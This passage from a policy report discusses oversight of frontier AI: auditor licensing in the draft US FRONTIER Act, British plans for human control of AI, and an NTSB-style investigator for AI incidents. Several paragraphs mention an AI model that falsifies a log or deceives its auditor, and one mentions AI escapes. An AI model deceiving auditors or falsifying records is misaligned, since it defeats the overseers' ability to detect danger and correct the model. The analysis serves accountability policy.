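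The auditors would cover specific threats. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and loss of control, which covers misalignment.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override state laws on AI development for three years. He argues that the government should build expertise now because it could not do so in the days or months after a crisis. He also worries about the incentives of auditors paid by AI companies. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits, though it was not yet in force when he wrote. He expects auditors there to compete to be the least trouble for their customers unless they fear lawsuits. The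 federal draft would shield auditors from claims over losses caused by the models they audit, so it would have to rely on the threat of losing a licence to deter lax audits.

Obernolte and Trahan turned the draft's frontier safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23 with four other members. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as still in committee in September. It would put a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in charge of licensing. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed auditor. Smaller developers would still need yearly checks that they were following their own safety plans.

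An auditor could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous. It could defend itself by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would give auditors a reason to record uncomfortable findings, including harmless ones. But the threat works only if somebody later discovers that the model was dangerous, and a model that deceives its auditor might go undetected for years.

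An auditor who found the falsified log could therefore be expected to report it and recommend changes. But Bullock points out that under the June draft, a developer that hired an auditor and opened its records might not have to act on the auditor's advice. According to BillTrack50, a service that summarises legislation, the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development or deployment, but only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. One false log would be very unlikely to meet that standard.

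### Britain's plans

In September 2026 a British parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI law. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The Prime Minister's Office set out those principles on November 30 in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham wants countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. He will use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

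These plans make control of AI itself central to British policy, which previously emphasised national security and crime. A duty to disclose risks as well as incidents could cover the falsified log. For now, AISI could study the log if the developer shared it, and the Cabinet committee could discuss AISI's findings, but neither could force the developer to share it. An international agreement would not change that unless Britain also passed a law.

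### An accident investigator for AI

The NTSB, the American transport accident investigator, has a broad mandate, with specialists in separate offices for different kinds of transport. It investigates accidents involving aircraft, trains, ships and pipelines, as well as selected road crashes. In 1974 Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation, whose mistakes it may have to examine.

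The board determines the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone or write safety rules. The Secretary of Transportation must answer recommendations addressed to the department within 90 days. People suing for damages cannot use the board's reports as evidence, so companies have somewhat less to lose by cooperating. The NIST centre has no equivalent of the 90-day rule. Such a rule would at least require someone in government to explain why they had ignored a finding.

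Accident investigators have also adapted to new technology. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software had detected her more than five seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian, because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. It also examined Uber's poor safety management and the human operator, who had been looking at a phone. The Dutch Safety Board, which covers many more sectors than its US counterpart, published a report in 2021 on security flaws in network software made by Citrix.

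The NTSB can investigate events in which nobody was hurt. In February 2023, for example, a FedEx cargo plane came within about 200 feet of a Southwest Airlines jet in fog at Austin, Texas, and the board carried out a full investigation.

It also has a rule that the FBI takes the lead if the Attorney General, after consulting the board's chair, decides that somebody may have caused an accident on purpose. An investigator of AI incidents could use the same rule, starting work on every serious case and handing over those in which a person turned out to be responsible. It would keep the case of the falsified log, which has no attacker.

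*The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a forum post about the June draft, reports that several of the draft's key provisions come from aviation safety. The proposals in Obernolte's summary do not include an independent investigator. Creating one would also require a rule that certain AI behaviour must be reported, because an investigator cannot choose to examine a log it does not know exists.

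Even then, a small board would be tempted to spend its time on dramatic escapes like the attack on Hugging Face. Congress could require it to investigate a set number of cases each year that caused no harm. The board would also depend on developers for technical help, much as the NTSB lets aircraft manufacturers take part in its investigations, but it would have less independent evidence than the NTSB for checking the developers' accounts.
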